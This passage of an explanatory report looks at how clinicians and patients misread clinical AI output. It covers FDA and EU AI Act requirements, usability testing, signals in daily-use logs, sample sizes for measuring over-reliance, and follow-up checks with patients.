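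Less experienced clinicians may be especially unlikely to investigate an AI's output. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinicians using a tool that predicts risks for kidney patients and pregnant women. Users could select a risk factor to see how it had changed over time. Senior clinicians explored the data more than junior clinicians and used it to challenge the AI, while junior clinicians used the tool to organise their own analysis. Overall, the tool made clinicians more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

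Even people who suspect a problem may not pursue it. After their experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who had only suspected something was wrong had kept the faulty part of the advice 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Those who had identified the mistake had kept it only 24% of the time. Participants reported what they had noticed after learning the answer, so their reports may be unreliable, but the results suggest that a vague doubt seldom leads to a follow-up question.

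Software could instead ask the first question once the advice is on the screen. Zheng and colleagues propose asking users to compare a recommended plan with their requirements, but have not tested this. Long conversations would rarely be practical on a ward. People spent six or seven minutes with the chatbots in the credit study, while hospital staff spent less than five seconds on the average pop-up alert. There might be time for only one question in a clinical tool, so that question should address the misreading most likely to harm the patient. For the sepsis chart, the question could be whether a falling score means the treatment is working.

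## Detecting misreading before release and in daily use

Before release, manufacturers can find misreadings by watching people use the software and asking them what its output means. Once the software is in daily use, hospitals mostly have to rely on clicks, orders and complaints, which can have many causes besides misreading.

### Choosing what to test

Human factors engineering, or usability engineering, means designing products around what their users can and can't do. The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, sets out a process for this. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, the US regulator, the FDA, puts more emphasis on specific activities and methods. The FDA describes these in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It revised this guidance in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human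 Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the core expectations stayed the same.

Manufacturers first list what users do with the device and identify the critical tasks. A task is critical if doing it incorrectly, or not doing it at all, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. The FDA focuses on how severe the harm could be because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate, and many errors appear only when people try the device.

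For the sepsis alert described earlier, the critical tasks would include noticing the alert, identifying the patient and examining them in time. Deciding what to do about a patient who has no alert is just as important, but a manufacturer could easily leave it off the list because it doesn't involve interacting with the software.

### Watching people, then asking them

In early tests, participants can think aloud as they use a prototype. The FDA doesn't accept this method in the final validation test, because people don't normally talk through what they are doing. In that test, participants use the finished design as independently as possible, in realistic conditions that may include distractions and several alarms at once. They should receive the same training as real users, then wait at least an hour before the test so that they have time to forget some of it.

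The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Clinicians and patients count as separate groups, so a test with 15 doctors would not show whether patients can use the same software.

Watching people doesn't reveal everything they believe. A nurse who examines every flagged patient may still think the others don't have sepsis. For critical information like this, the FDA recommends open, neutrally worded questions. "What does it tell you if a patient has no alert?" is better than "Could a patient without an alert still have sepsis?", which hints at the answer.

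Testers interview participants last. Some participants make several errors without noticing, while others make none but point out something confusing that could have caused one. Testers also ask about close calls, in which a participant makes a mistake and corrects it before it could do harm.

### Tracing errors to their causes

Suppose three of 15 nurses in a simulated ward fail to examine a flagged patient. The observer records the same error each time, but the interviews reveal different causes:

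| What the nurse says | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "I never saw it." | The alert was hidden behind another window. | Keep the alert on top. |
| "I clicked OK, so the doctor knew." | The nurse misread the button. | Replace "OK" with a button that names the action. |
| "Another patient had stopped breathing." | The nurse understood the alert but had a more urgent task. | Let the nurse pass the alert to a colleague. |

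Only the second nurse misread the alert. Rewording it would have done nothing for the other two.

The FDA prefers manufacturers to remove a hazard by changing the design. Protective measures, such as warning screens, come next, and written instructions and training come last because users may forget them or not have them available. If a manufacturer wants to fix a failed test by adding a sentence to the manual, it has to provide new data showing that the change works. The same requirement should apply to the scope statements discussed earlier.

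Fifteen people are enough to find common misreadings but not rare ones. If 20% of users misread an output, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will do so is 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). If 5% misread it, the chance is only 54%. If none of the 15 misreads it, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

A short test also can't reveal automation complacency that develops over months of use. Someone who checks every recommendation during the test may later stop checking.

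### What US rules require

None of the main US and EU rules requires every manufacturer to prove that users understand an AI's output. US regulations require manufacturers of certain devices to validate their designs, but the FDA only recommends how to test usability.

Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has also used new guidance on which test results to include in an application to sell a device. The agency explained the guidance in a public meeting, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers submit a full report with validation results if the device has new or affected critical tasks, unless its history, complexity or existing safeguards justify leaving the results out. Otherwise, a summary or written rationale is enough. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device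 Submissions*, expects reviewers to ask for the results in many cases anyway.

One of the FDA's examples is software that detects lesions in the gut. If the manufacturer improves the algorithm without changing the interface, users, intended use or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a brief summary. This makes sense for how people operate the device, but a new algorithm can change what the same display means. Suppose an update finds more lesions but raises more false alarms. A highlighted spot would look the same as before but be less likely to be a lesion, so a doctor used to the old version could overestimate the risk.

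Some decision support doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't review it before release. The current rules are in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that it must be intended to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

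For software to meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and that the software show relevant gaps in the patient's data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its recommendations properly. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

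The guidance adds that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check that their software meets the fourth criterion. It doesn't require them to show that clinicians understand the basis for a recommendation. Clinicians may misunderstand that basis even when they can review it, as the misread sources in the CORA study suggest.

The FDA came closest to asking for proof of comprehension in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It calls it important to demonstrate that users can understand and apply the output when making clinical decisions, and suggests, for example, a clinical study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they then did. It also warns that manufacturers may need to address misinterpretation even where the possible harm is not serious. But this advice applies to manufacturers that choose to use usability tests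 as evidence of safety, and the guidance is still a draft. The agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Regulation of generative AI is further behind. In September 2026, MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The month before, the FDA (2026) had asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices and monitor them after release. Patients are therefore already using chatbots that have not had this kind of premarket review.

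### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it when necessary and remain aware of automation bias.

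Neither article specifies a comprehension test. A manufacturer might try to comply by supplying clear instructions and a warning about automation bias, but people who know about the bias can still follow wrong advice. Article 13 is about professional users, so it doesn't require output that a patient can interpret.

These articles don't yet apply to clinical AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the high-risk obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* lists medical devices in the second group. The requirements for devices could still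 change. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission can limit them where device law already contains similar ones.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Testing whether users understand |
|---|---|---|
| FDA human factors guidance | Final, but not binding | Recommended for critical information |
| FDA decision support guidance | Final, but not binding | May be needed in some cases |
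| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Draft | Recommended if the manufacturer relies on usability evidence |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but not yet applicable to clinical AI | No test specified |

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) argues that EU law gives patients grounds to seek an explanation but doesn't define what makes one meaningful. Those grounds may be narrower than this suggests, because the AI Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) covers only systems on a specific list, which includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general. Ankolekar proposes judging explanations by whether patients can use them. After an appointment, for example, a patient should be able to say what the AI recommended, how confident it was, what its main limits were and what the alternatives are.

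### Signals in daily use

The FDA's draft suggests that manufacturers monitor changes in users' behaviour after release, along with changes in patients and data. Hospitals can look for several signs of misreading, but each has other possible causes:

| Signal | Possible misreading | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor accepts almost every recommendation | The doctor takes suggestions for confirmed diagnoses. | The software is usually right, and the doctor checks it. |
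| A doctor overrides most alerts | The doctor thinks they concern a single abnormal reading. | The patients are already receiving treatment. |
| A decision takes two seconds | The doctor read only the first few words. | The doctor had already reached the same conclusion. |
| Nobody opens the sources | The doctor takes the presence of a citation as proof. | The doctor knows the guideline well. |
| The order doesn't match the advice | The doctor misread the dose. | The patient's kidneys can't tolerate the usual dose. |
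| A patient repeats a question | The patient didn't understand the first answer. | The patient's symptoms have changed. |
| Staff report a missed stroke | A doctor took a missing flag as an all-clear. | The scan never reached the software. |
| A chart review finds that nobody acted on a high risk score | The team didn't realise that the score called for action. | The patient had declined further treatment. |

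Combining signals can rule out some of these explanations. A doctor who orders 50 mg when the software recommends 5 mg may disagree with the recommendation. If the doctor first clicked "accept", disagreement is unlikely, and the doctor probably misread the dose or mistyped it. If the doctor then corrects the order before the patient is harmed, the hospital should still record it as a close call.

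The time a user takes is a particularly weak sign of misreading. In validation tests, the FDA treats time as a meaningful measure of success only when speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator. A patient's repeated question is often more useful because its wording can show what the patient misread.

Incident reports can reveal misreadings that don't show up in click data. The FDA's letter about stroke software, for example, drew on reports from practice. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but a harmless misreading of software that works as designed may go unreported. A harmful misreading can also go unnoticed if one doctor reads the risk score and another sees the patient's outcome months later.

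### What logs and eye movements can show

Experiments suggest that people who check less make more mistakes. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, recorded whether 120 medical students opened a drug reference while prescribing for invented patients. Students who didn't open the relevant reference missed more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them, and accepted more false alerts. Fewer students opened the reference when they had faulty decision support than when they had none. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to open the reference, so more careful students may have both checked more and made fewer mistakes.

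Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at information on the screen. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained people as they searched noisy images for a target. People with software that marked likely targets looked at less of each image. In one of the two experiments, they also missed more of the targets the software had not marked.

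People may have searched less because they took a missing mark to mean there was no target, or because they knew the software missed some targets but wanted to save effort. Their eye movements would be the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to ask them what they thought a missing mark meant.

Timestamps can prevent a hospital from blaming the AI for mistakes it didn't cause. In the trauma experiment, clinicians had usually chosen their wrong answer before the AI's wrong recommendation appeared. Chart reviews can show that an override was probably reasonable, as in the headache trial.

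### Why acceptance rates are not enough

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The doctors at one hospital accept 90% of all the recommendations, regardless of whether they are right. The doctors at another recognise every wrong recommendation but also reject 50 right ones.

| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Acceptances in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
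| First hospital | 855 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 900 |
| Second hospital | 900 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 900 |

The logs are identical, although the first hospital's doctors accepted 45 wrong recommendations and the second's accepted none.

Tracking the acceptance rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If a software update doubled the number of wrong recommendations to 100, the first hospital's doctors would accept 90 of them, and their acceptance rate would still be 90%. If the hospital also tracked the AI's accuracy, a steady acceptance rate after accuracy fell would be a useful warning, because careful doctors should start rejecting more advice when it gets worse.

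Reviewing only the overrides would be misleading too. At the first hospital, 95 of the 100 rejected recommendations were right and five were wrong, so a reviewer would conclude that the doctors trusted the AI too little. The 45 accepted errors would all be in the unreviewed charts. Reviewing a random sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations would avoid this mistake.

### How many decisions a hospital would need

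To estimate relative self-reliance (RSR), a hospital needs cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The number of these cases depends on the expected rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error, d:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With an RSR near 65% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives:

n = 3.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 88 cases

Such cases made up 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, or about 6.5%. At that rate, a hospital would need about 1,350 decisions to find 88 such cases. Halving the margin to five points would take about 5,400 decisions.

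Testing more accurate software requires a larger sample because there are fewer mistakes to study. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. If a hospital's software were wrong in 5%, and clinicians were initially right in the same share of those cases, the hospital would need about 3,400 decisions to get the original ten-point margin.

These figures assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. If each doctor made 20 decisions and the correlation between one doctor's decisions were 0.1, the required sample would be 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 3,900 decisions instead of 1,350.

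The hospital would have to record clinicians' first answers and find the correct diagnosis for each decision, usually by reviewing the patient's chart. At ten minutes each, 1,350 reviews would take 225 hours.

### Test cases in live work

Hospitals can add test cases to clinicians' normal work instead of waiting for the AI to make mistakes. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A hospital could pair an old, anonymised scan with deliberately wrong AI advice and put it in a radiologist's queue.

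This takes far fewer cases. If clinicians would get about half of the test cases right without advice, as in the CORA study when the AI was wrong, around 170 test cases would include the 88 needed. Twenty radiologists each reading one a week would finish in about nine weeks. The hospital would still have to record their first answers, or give some radiologists the same cases without advice for comparison.

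Test cases must never attach wrong advice to a real patient's care. Even a case with an invented patient can cause harm if a radiologist calls the stroke team for it or leaves an urgent scan waiting. The software therefore needs to reveal the test as soon as the radiologist submits an answer, and tests should stop when the department is busy. The hospital should tell staff in advance that it uses test cases, although this may make them more alert than usual. It also needs to assure them that it will use the results to improve the system and not to discipline them, or they may concentrate on spotting the tests.

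### Short questions for staff

Software can also show a small random sample of users a question about what an output means, like the earlier one about a falling sepsis score.

In the health system with about 53,000 pop-up alerts a month, asking a ten-second question after one alert in 50 would take staff only about three hours a month in total.

A question asked after the decision shows normal behaviour better than one asked before, which may prompt people to think again. But if an answer reveals a dangerous misreading, the software has to correct it immediately, and someone may need to check on the patient. The results will be biased if the busiest staff skip the question, since they may be the most likely to misread the alert.

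### Follow-up calls to patients

For printed instructions, a phone call may be the only chance to find a misreading. If a nurse had called Anna, the pneumonia patient in the earlier example, on Saturday and asked which tablets she would take the next day, her answer would have revealed that she planned to restart the ramipril too soon. If the nurse had asked only whether she understood her instructions, Anna would probably have said yes.

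What patients say on the phone may not match what they do. The FDA warns against relying on self-reports alone in studies of devices used at home, because patients' reports can be incomplete or inaccurate. The nurse could ask the patient to read out the labels on the tablets they have taken that day or, with the patient's permission, compare their account with pharmacy records.

Calls take much more staff time than questions on a screen. Ten-minute calls to 100 patients would take almost 17 hours, not counting unanswered calls. Patients who are very ill, hard of hearing or not fluent in the nurse's language may be the hardest to reach and the most likely to have misunderstood. A hospital that counts only completed calls could therefore underestimate how many patients misunderstood.

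Before the patient goes home, the hospital should ask for permission to call. When the nurse calls, they should confirm who has answered before mentioning any medical details. The nurse has to correct any dangerous mistake during the call, even if this makes it harder to study what would have happened without the correction. To measure how well the instructions worked, the hospital should record the patient's first answer before the nurse corrects it.
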